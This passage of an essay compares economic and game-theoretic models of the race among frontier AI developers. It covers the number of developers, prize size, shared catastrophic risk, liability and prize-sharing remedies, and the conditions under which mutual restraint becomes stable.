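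Ostrom found that long-lasting commons tended to have clear limits on who could use them, rules that the users could help change, and monitors who were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties usually started small and grew for repeat offenders. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries. Her work shows that people can escape such traps, but not that they are likely to.

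Leading AI developers resemble these communities in that they are few, know of one another and expect to keep dealing with one another. But the analogy fails in several important ways. Because a pasture can recover from a bad season, villagers could learn from their mistakes and let a first offender off lightly, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it. Villagers who ruined their pasture also lost their own livelihood, while much of the harm from AI could fall on people who had no part in making the rules. A developer may hope that being first will put it permanently ahead, but a villager could not take over the pasture forever by grazing one extra cow. Rivals also cannot judge a developer's safety work as easily as a neighbour can count cows. Finally, Törbel had centuries to refine its rules, while AI changes within months.

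### Selection does not set the rules

Alanya's fishers still wanted as many fish as they could get after they adopted their system, but the system changed how a fisher could succeed. The Price equation allows for such changes because its covariance can be positive or negative. In the example of the AI agents, suppose inspectors catch enough lawbreaking agents to cut the lawbreakers' growth from 30% to 10% per generation. The agents still compete, but the law-abiding share now rises from 50% to 52% in one generation, to 70% after ten and to almost 99% after fifty.

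Alexander would reply that competition also shapes the rules. Governments competing for business may weaken their regulations to attract it, and politicians who need donations may do what companies ask. This could make good rules hard to obtain, but it is a claim about politics and needs evidence of how governments behave. Sweden charged competing power stations for pollution, and aviation regulators raised safety standards while airlines competed. Selection can explain which developers and AI systems survive under a given set of rules, but not which rules people will adopt.

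## What happens when the number of developers changes

Governments can change the number of developers in a race by approving or blocking mergers, restricting chip sales and funding their own projects. It is less clear whether having fewer developers would be safer. In the 2013 model, adding teams could raise or lower the risk. Two economic models from 2026 point more clearly towards greater danger with more developers, although one divides a fixed amount of resources among them and the other assumes that each new developer brings its own.

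### Dividing the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more developers, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

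The model also has a critical number of developers, below which a developer can expect to gain by building AGI. Above that number, developers still race, although each can expect to lose even after counting the prize.

To see how this can happen, suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, while a catastrophe is worth −200 to every developer. In a small field, the winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. In a larger field, developers neglect safety and the chance rises to 40%, so winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Every developer would now be better off if nobody built AGI. But a developer that loses to an equally careless rival can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80, because it suffers from any catastrophe and has no chance of gaining the 100, so winning is still better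 than losing by 60.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school. A catastrophe would affect developers whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". In the example, the catastrophe lowers a developer's average payoff by 80 whether it wins or loses, so the danger does not affect the comparison.

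The reasoning is weaker for a developer that could reduce the danger by dropping out. Its departure might hardly matter if it has ten rivals, but could end or considerably slow the race if it has only one. The reasoning also requires developers to believe that the danger is high. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues suggest that their model helps explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions. Yudkowsky and Soares would attribute more of that behavior to optimism.

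In this model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer developers than the critical number, but raises the risk if there are more.

A plausible reason is timing. When winning is worth 40, a developer wants speed both to beat its rivals and to get something valuable sooner. When winning is worth −20, it still wants to beat its rivals, but it also wants to postpone a likely loss, which is a reason to go slower. If everyone has more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one developer does, so that developer's wish to hasten or postpone it matters less. This weakens a reason for speed in a small field, where more of the extra resources can then go to safety, but weakens a reason for restraint in a large one.

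Limiting developers' compute could therefore backfire when there are only a few of them. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability. But the critical number presumably depends on the size of the prize, the damage from a catastrophe and how much safety a given amount of spending buys. Nobody has measured these for AI, so a government could not be sure whether the number of developers was above or below the critical number.

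### The price of another month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what would persuade a developer to finish one month later. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything they stood to gain. Otherwise, each has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. A developer that finishes early is more likely to win it.

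Four quantities determine how fast the developers go:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain, which is one half when there are three of them.
- *κ* measures how much the contest rewards an early finish. Gan uses 0.075 a month, at which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

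Delay can reduce danger because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more when they reach each stage. But it also prolongs exposure to existing systems. Let *V* be the total net reduction in hazard over the whole period if every developer takes one more month.

Now suppose that the developers are level and only one of them waits. Each is responsible for 1/*N* of the hazard, so the delay saves *V*/*N*. The developer loses *r* by being paid later. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance of winning falls by *κ* times its present chance of winning, 1/*N*, times its chance of losing, (*N* − 1)/*N*. The prize is a fraction *π* of the total value, and the developer expects 1/*N* of that total, so the fall costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of what it expects to receive. Waiting is worthwhile if

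*V*/*N* > *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, which is the same as *V* > *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. In the main scenario, the slower the developers go, the less hazard another month of delay prevents, so each slows down until *V* has fallen to the hurdle. Under a common rule, they all wait together. The delay then saves the whole of *V*, nobody's odds of winning change, and the only loss is *r*.

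With three developers, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The prize is worth three times as much as each developer's own business, so *π* is 0.6 with two developers and about 0.43 with four. The results are:

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
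| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing one of three developers lowers the risk a lot, but the two that remain are still more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. A common rule lowers the risk much further without removing anybody. But the rule's research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and the developers finish at all only because their compute doubles every six months. If the rule may delay them by no more than a year, for example because of a foreign rival, it can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47%.

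Gan's model probably exaggerates the difference between three developers and four. Safety always gets 5% of compute in the model, so developers can spend at most 95% on capability research, which would leave none for customers. Gan leaves income from customers out of the developers' payoffs. Real developers need that income, or investors who expect it, to pay for their chips.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace that rule would set, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement the rule would bring. Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 would not slow the race either, since it covers safety controls and audits but not speed. Improvements in safety research also lose some of their effect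 because developers respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the faster pace would raise it to 66%.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Two effects raise the hurdle above the level of the common rule. Each developer counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, which is an externality, and developers compete for the prize. With three developers, the externality adds 0.5 percentage points to the hurdle and the competition adds 7.5.

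It would be natural to conclude that the contest causes almost all the danger. Gan tests this by removing the forces separately and together:

| Chance of catastrophe with three developers | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts a third of the hazard it adds | 75% | 12% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds | 33% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement from removing both the contest and the externality. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards provides the remaining 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

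The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs a safety benefit three times as large before it will give up any private advantage, including a better chance at the prize. When each developer counts all the hazard it adds, the hurdle drops from 8.3% to 2.75%, even though the contest is as intense as before. The share of the danger caused by competition therefore has no single value in this model.

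The contest's share of the hurdle is large partly because of how Gan chose *κ*. There is no direct measurement of how much a head start is worth, so Gan set *κ* to the value that would lead three developers to put half of their compute into capability research. Discounting and the externality add up to a hurdle of only 0.75%, far too small to explain that much research at such a high level of danger, so the rest has to come from the contest.

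If AI is less dangerous, a weaker contest is enough to make developers hurry. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the improvement drops to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would make developers spend more than half their compute on capability research. Gan notes that median estimates of the risk from surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume development at full speed. A developer that believed such figures might therefore rush even if it gained no competitive advantage by doing so.

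### What the percentages assume

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing arrangements within the scenario, but not for forecasting what two or four real companies would do.

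The main scenario also assumes that the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many developers there are. When a fourth developer joins, each becomes responsible for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third. This isolates the effect on incentives, but a real newcomer would probably add some danger, because it would have another powerful system that could go wrong.

Gan also considers a version in which each developer adds a fixed hazard. A newcomer then no longer reduces the share of the hazard that the others count, and the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all stand to gain. Gan's formula puts the hurdle at 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so individual developers may become more careful as the field grows beyond three. The total risk still increases in Gan's calculations for one to five developers, because more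 developers are adding hazard. The case against a larger field therefore does not depend entirely on recklessness, much as in the earlier example of ten developers with no interest in beating one another.

### If developers published everything

Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness could slow developers as much as a common rule would. If every developer immediately publishes each discovery about capability, they all work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together. The contest then disappears because nobody can get ahead.

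Sharing discoveries also removes the externality. In an ordinary race, a developer that does more research gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but counts only 1/*N* of the hazard it adds. With shared discoveries, the same research is only 1/*N* of the effort behind everyone's progress, so it brings the developer's own finish forward by only 1/*N* as much. The benefit and the hazard the developer counts are then reduced by the same factor, and the condition for waiting becomes *V* > *r*, as under a common rule.

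Bostrom's warning that openness could make a race tighter concerns developers that share algorithms but still finish separately. It doesn't apply to Gan's ideal case, because no developer there is ahead of the others.

Real releases are much closer to Bostrom's case. A developer that delays publication keeps a head start, and at Gan's value of *κ*, a three-month lead would improve its odds against a rival by about 25%. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever is published. No developer has an obvious reason to publish first, since it would give away its advantage and get nothing in return. A requirement to publish would itself have to be a common rule, and it would also give criminals access to the discoveries.

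The AI Futures Project proposes using the same incentive on a smaller scale. It would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 25%, for safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A developer that secretly used this compute to improve capability would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Regulators would then not have to decide which experiments count as safety research, which the group expects to be very hard. The group admits that developers might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. It would set the minimum at about 5% at first and raise it if the arrangement worked.

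### One developer alone

With a single developer, *N* − 1 is zero, so the contest term in Gan's formula drops out and the hurdle is *r*. A monopoly would be as careful as three developers under a common rule, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

That result depends on whose losses the developer counts. In Gan's model, both the monopoly and the common rule protect only what the developers themselves stand to gain, and neither accounts for the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else. A monopoly owner who expected to die in the catastrophe would have a strong reason to be careful, but would still be weighing only their own life and fortune rather than billions of lives.

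The same gap exists for less extreme harms. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models one firm deciding how widely to deploy an AI system that attackers might exploit. The risk of a breach may lead the firm to deploy less than it otherwise would, but still more than is best for society, because outsiders bear part of the loss.

A dominant company might have further reasons to be careless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that companies on which critical sectors depend may have an incentive to take excessive risks. For example, they might expect a government to rescue them, as governments rescued large banks in 2008.

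Concentrated power is a danger even if the technology works as intended. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined whether Western countries should combine their AGI development in one project. Their best guess is that this would do more harm than good, although they stress their uncertainty. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project could also keep its most advanced systems to itself, because competition would not force it to sell them. A small group could more easily make those systems secretly loyal to it and use them to seize power. A government could impose checks and balances, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that a monopoly could abandon these more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

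Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that centralisation would reduce racing as much as it first appears to. Teams inside the project might compete with one another, and China might respond by speeding up its own work. Regulation might restrain several separate projects about as well, and rivals sometimes improve safety by scrutinising each other's systems. A crucial disagreement is about the size of the risk from misalignment, which they put below 10%. Someone who accepted the 75% in Gan's scenario would have much more reason to tolerate a monopoly.

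A government might create a single project in order to race other states. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project would end the contest between American developers but intensify the one between states. Better security is a stronger argument for a single project. According to a RAND report the paper also cites, companies without government help may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

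A developer with a comfortable lead could use it to be safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer that can finish a year late and still be ahead of its rival. Because its compute quadruples during that year, it can spend the year on safety research and then repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, provided that safety research is productive enough for the plan to work. In the contest model, a one-year delay left the chance at 47% because safety never got more than 5% of compute.

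Few companies would choose this plan, because customers would get nothing for the first two years. Gan instead has a regulator limit the monthly hazard. Removing a developer's rivals may give it time to work on safety, but something else has to make it use the time for that.

### What sets the number in 2026

The cost of compute keeps most companies out of the race. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems, and that each system cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, so companies with large markets can spread the cost over more customers. By late 2026, some commentators were describing a race between only two companies. But a company that has fallen behind may still put pressure on its rivals. At Gan's value of *κ*, a developer one year behind a rival still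 has two fifths of that rival's chance of winning the prize.

Chip export controls make it harder for foreign developers to compete. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes going further by denying advanced chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, so the policy would deliberately reduce the number of developers.

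Copying can increase the number of competitive developers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can bring it close to the frontier for much less than the leader spent. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. To the extent that rivals depend on copying, a leader that pauses loses less of its lead than the usual argument for racing assumes.

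Mergers reduce the number of developers without reducing their total resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers then shift resources from speed to safety. Gan's figures suggest that a merger leaving two developers would not be enough by itself. Each merger also brings the industry closer to the concentration of power that worries Davidson and Hadshar.

A public project could make the race safer even though it adds a developer. UChicago Harris reports that a public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious, and that Switzerland is pursuing a similar model. In the example with invented numbers, losing to a careless rival is worth −80 to a developer on average. If a public project had only a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, losing to it would be worth −10. A private developer would then rather lose to the public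 project than win with a system that had a 40% chance of catastrophe, which is worth −20. This benefit depends entirely on the public project's caution, because a project that took the same risks as its competitors would only add another developer to the race.

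## What happens when the prize and the shared harm change

What developers stand to win or lose can change even if nobody enters or leaves the race. People who think the AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (LessWrong, August 2026), gives one version of this argument. A country can build nuclear weapons and deter attacks without using them, because it can retaliate. But if building a superintelligent AI is the same act as using it, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The post, written by a philosophy teacher, replies that this threshold depends on the payoffs and could be much lower.

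### When mutual restraint is stable

In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither does, both get 0. A side that builds alone wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's system causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, in which case each side gets −*D*. Otherwise, the winner gets *W* and the loser gets −*W*.

Building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average. This is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if

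(1 − *q*)*W* > *qD*, which is the same as *q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% is right only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good.

Now suppose the rival builds. Restraint is then worth −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Building is worth −*qD*, because the chances of winning and losing to the rival cancel out. Building is therefore better by (1 − *q*)*W*, however bad a catastrophe would be. The table shows one side's payoffs with *W* = 10 and *D* = 90:

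| Chance of catastrophe and choice | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, restrain | 0 | −14 |
| 5%, build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20%, restrain | 0 | −26 |
| 20%, build | −10 | −18 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, it is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

How much trust does restraint require? If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when

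*pqD* > (1 − *q*)*W*.

A side with no idea what its rival will do might set *p* at one half. Restraint is then the better choice only if *q* exceeds 2*W*/(2*W* + *D*), which is about 18% when *D* is 9*W*. With the same *D*, a side choosing restraint would need to be at least 63% sure that its rival would hold back if *q* were 15%, and at least 26% sure if *q* were 30%.

The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and infers that cooperation should be possible by the companies' own estimates. With *D* at 9*W*, however, a 10% risk is exactly at the threshold for restraint, and a developer would have to be certain that its rival would also hold back. With *D* at 99*W*, a 10% risk would justify restraint even if the rival had only a one-in-ten chance of holding back. The ratio of *D* to *W* therefore matters as much as the probability of harm, which is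 what people usually argue about.

That ratio also depends on who is deciding. According to an essay in Time, most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might. A reader of the LessWrong post adds that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see a fast race as the difference between dying and living almost forever. Such a person might put *W* close to *D*, and would then prefer restraint only if the risk were much higher.

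The penalty for losing to a rival does not affect the threshold, because the threshold compares a side's payoffs from building alone and from mutual restraint, and the side does not lose to its rival in either case. A larger penalty therefore cannot turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does mean that a side must be more confident its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. At *q* = 20% and *D* = 9*W*, a side must be 44% sure of this if the penalty is *W*, and 62% sure if it is 3*W*.

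The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's system could too, joining the race would add danger. Suppose each system independently has a 20% chance of causing one. The chance that at least one does is 36%, so mutual racing is worth −32.4 in the example, while restraint against a racing rival is still worth −26. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does. The author acknowledges that this can happen. But if the two systems share a flaw, the second adds little danger and the game is still a stag hunt.

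### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper that he revised in 2026. Two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is safe, gains *V*. The other gets nothing. A catastrophe costs both states *D*, so their expected payoffs are

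first: (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD* − *I*

second: −*qD*

The expected harm, *qD*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better if *V* is greater than *I*/(1 − *q*), however large *D* is.

Suppose *q* is 20%, *I* is 40 and *D* is 1,000. Each state wants to deploy first once *V* passes 50, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* passes 300. The "suicide region" lies between those values, where a state deploys at an expected loss because coming second would be worse. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 550 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region. A more likely disaster deters deployment a little, because it reduces the chance of enjoying the prize. Raising *q* to 50%, for example, raises the lower limit to 80.

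The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong post's game, in the column where the rival builds. At *q* = 20%, a side expects to lose 18 to catastrophe whether it builds or not, so only the prize affects its choice. The two results therefore rest on different assumptions about whether the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival is certain to deploy, *p* is 0 in the condition for restraint, *pqD* > (1 − *q*)*W*, and no disaster is bad enough to make restraint worthwhile. If the rival has even a 10% chance of holding back, a large enough disaster can deter deployment, though with *q* at 20%, *D* would have to be more than 40 times *W*.

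Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, obtain both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt from one model. Two countries choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, which gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting *c*. With *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, that gain is 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 10 and a stag hunt if *c* is 40. In both games, once one country has accelerated, the other loses *c* whatever it does, so it gains 24 by accelerating too.

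Tan explains the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The distinction is useful, but a racing rival will not necessarily deploy at the same moment. Tan's payoffs compare deploying first now with letting the rival deploy first now, at the same level of safety. His model also assumes that safety improves with research time. Suppose *V* is 60 and waiting delays the first deployment by a month, which cuts the risk from 20% to 19%. Deploying now is worth −192, and waiting is worth −190 even if the rival then wins. The extra month is worth more when *D* is larger, so the harm no longer cancels out of the comparison.

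The harm also doesn't cancel when one side is safer than the other, and the results can be worse. In the same example, a state that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30% expects to prevent a loss of 100 by going first. That is more than the 40 it costs to deploy, so it would deploy even if AI had no economic value. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. Each side can believe that it is the safer one, and then a greater fear of catastrophe will make both race faster.

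### A moratorium from self-interest

A careful developer could still beat a reckless one, and Roussel and colleagues include this possibility in the two-state model mentioned earlier. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses gives up speed for complete safety but can still finish first. If the two are equally capable and luck plays a fairly small part, a pausing state beats a racing one 18% of the time, so a pause reduces the danger even when the rival is certain to race.

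They measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. For equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

| Conditions | Both race | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

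In the middle column, the states are in a stag hunt. In the last column, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. Restraint is easier when winning brings a smaller advantage or when it is uncertain who will win, because a state then gains less by cutting corners.

If one state is ahead, the laggard is usually the obstacle to a joint pause. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. The leader will pause even if the laggard races, provided a catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard won't join the pause until that ratio reaches 3.6, because racing is its best chance to overtake.

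These thresholds are lower than they would be if pausing meant stopping, because in this model one state still wins the prize when both pause. In the LessWrong post's game, where nobody wins under mutual restraint, a 15% risk makes restraint stable only if a catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. The model therefore supports an agreement to proceed carefully better than it supports a ban.

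Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers and the AI safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but we can infer little from it about how governments would weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, and the model depends on that comparison.

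### Making the winner pay or share

Tan proposes two remedies for the cancellation. One is a liability that falls only on whoever deploys. The rival does not share this liability, so it does not cancel out when either side compares going first with going second. Tan calculates that a liability of 2*D* would make the first to deploy as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses. In the earlier example, neither side would then deploy until *V* passed 550, instead of 50.

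Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so Tan would require a deposit. A developer would forfeit it for deploying a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. But he calculates the amount, 2*D* or 2,000 in the example, as if the developer would pay only after a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance of happening. If the developer always forfeits the deposit for uncertified deployment, 400 would deter it just as much. The scheme would then depend heavily on whether the certifiers could detect a dangerous system.

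Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule is more practical for disasters that people would survive, and points out that a smaller liability would still help. His total counts only the two competitors' losses. If they were companies, the liability would need to be larger to cover the harm to everyone else.

Tan's other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of 45% would also raise the threshold to 550. If the prize is split equally, neither side gains by going first, and each might wait for the other to pay for even a safe system. Tan considers too much delay a less serious mistake than too little, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction.

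Developers could also share the prize voluntarily through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added one to the 2013 race model. Suppose everyone's capability is public, and the leader has a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Now suppose both developers pledge half their winnings to good causes, and regard giving the winnings away as 30% as bad as a disaster. Losing the race is then less bad for them, as if enmity had fallen to 0.29, so the leader can be completely safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.85 even though it gives away half the prize, and its rival's doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

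The clause would take effect only if every developer joined, so that no developer would be put at a disadvantage by joining alone. Bova and colleagues find that developers have most reason to join when a race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities.

That conclusion seems too optimistic. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause would give up profits for nothing. In the paper's standard example, with two developers, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader is that far ahead in 56% of races. It would have promised the money before knowing it would be ahead, so someone would have to enforce the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

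### How large is the prize?

Much of the case for racing rests on the belief that the first developer of AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They accept that very advanced AI might overpower a country that has only today's systems, but doubt that it would overpower one whose AI is only slightly less advanced. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture even if AI designs them.

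A large lead may be hard to keep, because rivals can distil or steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that stopping the best-equipped states would take level five. A country that feared permanent domination might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. That would reduce the leader's chance of collecting the prize but risk war.

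It is also unclear where the race would end. Countries compete economically, but "there is no GDP race", as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, because no level of output settles the contest. If AGI doesn't settle it either, a country that comes second can still catch up. The winner would not be safe, since it could lose control of a later system or someone could misuse one. The second country might also do better by benefiting from the first one's efforts, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues list but leave out of their model.

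Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case with a table of payoffs. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to reflect the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a side with any doubt about its rival should still race. The argument needs another reason to hold back, such as the additional benefits they expect from cooperation.

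They do not say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think states were racing to AGI yet, citing low government investment and the many models that anyone could download. Their doubts about world domination apply less to companies, which can race for a much smaller prize.

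For companies, the prize is mainly commercial leadership, which is worth less when rivals can imitate quickly. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the prize is half of what three developers stand to gain. If the prize were a quarter, the hazard a month's delay must prevent to be worthwhile would fall from 8.3% to 4.5%.

Imitation also narrows the capability gap between rivals, which can offset the benefit of a smaller prize. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If imitation halves both the lead and enmity, the leader's safety level stays the same.

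People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AI could soon speed up AI research, so a small lead would grow too quickly for rivals to catch up through imitation or theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". He considers a treaty fanciful for the same reason. He expects governments that take AI seriously enough to fear a catastrophe to also see that military and economic dominance is at stake, and thinks either side could break out of an agreement before the other could respond.

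This is a serious objection to relying on imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make the systems harder for anyone to control, and a country that loses control of its AI has no advantage it can use. This risk lowers the expected value of winning, but it does not show that a fast leader would always lose control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the possibility of world domination seriously but warns that at most one party could win, and that the winner might not be the United States.

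Even if the first mover would gain a decisive advantage, the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of Aschenbrenner's argument concerns the danger of being left behind, but in the LessWrong post's game, that fear gives a state reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. If the rival holds back, the temptation to race comes from what the state would gain by winning. A government that dreads domination but has little wish to dominate others would therefore prefer mutual restraint even if the risk of catastrophe were fairly low. It would also need unusually good evidence that its rival was holding back, because it would lose so much if it were wrong.

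## Whether rival developers can slow down together

Most of the models so far make restraint look harder than it is, because in them each developer chooses once and cannot respond to its rivals. Real developers see their rivals' releases and can change their plans within weeks.

Repetition can make restraint stable even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, each developer gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from mutual racing and 5 from racing alone. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *δ*, and that each developer holds back until the other races, then races forever. A developer that keeps holding back expects a total of 4/(1 − *δ*). One that races first gets 5 once and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Holding back is at least as good if *δ* is one half or more, although mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

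In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, warn that one-time games are likely to "skew us towards undue pessimism". But they note that the race may resemble a one-time game if AI progress is very rapid, presumably because the loser would have little chance to respond.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

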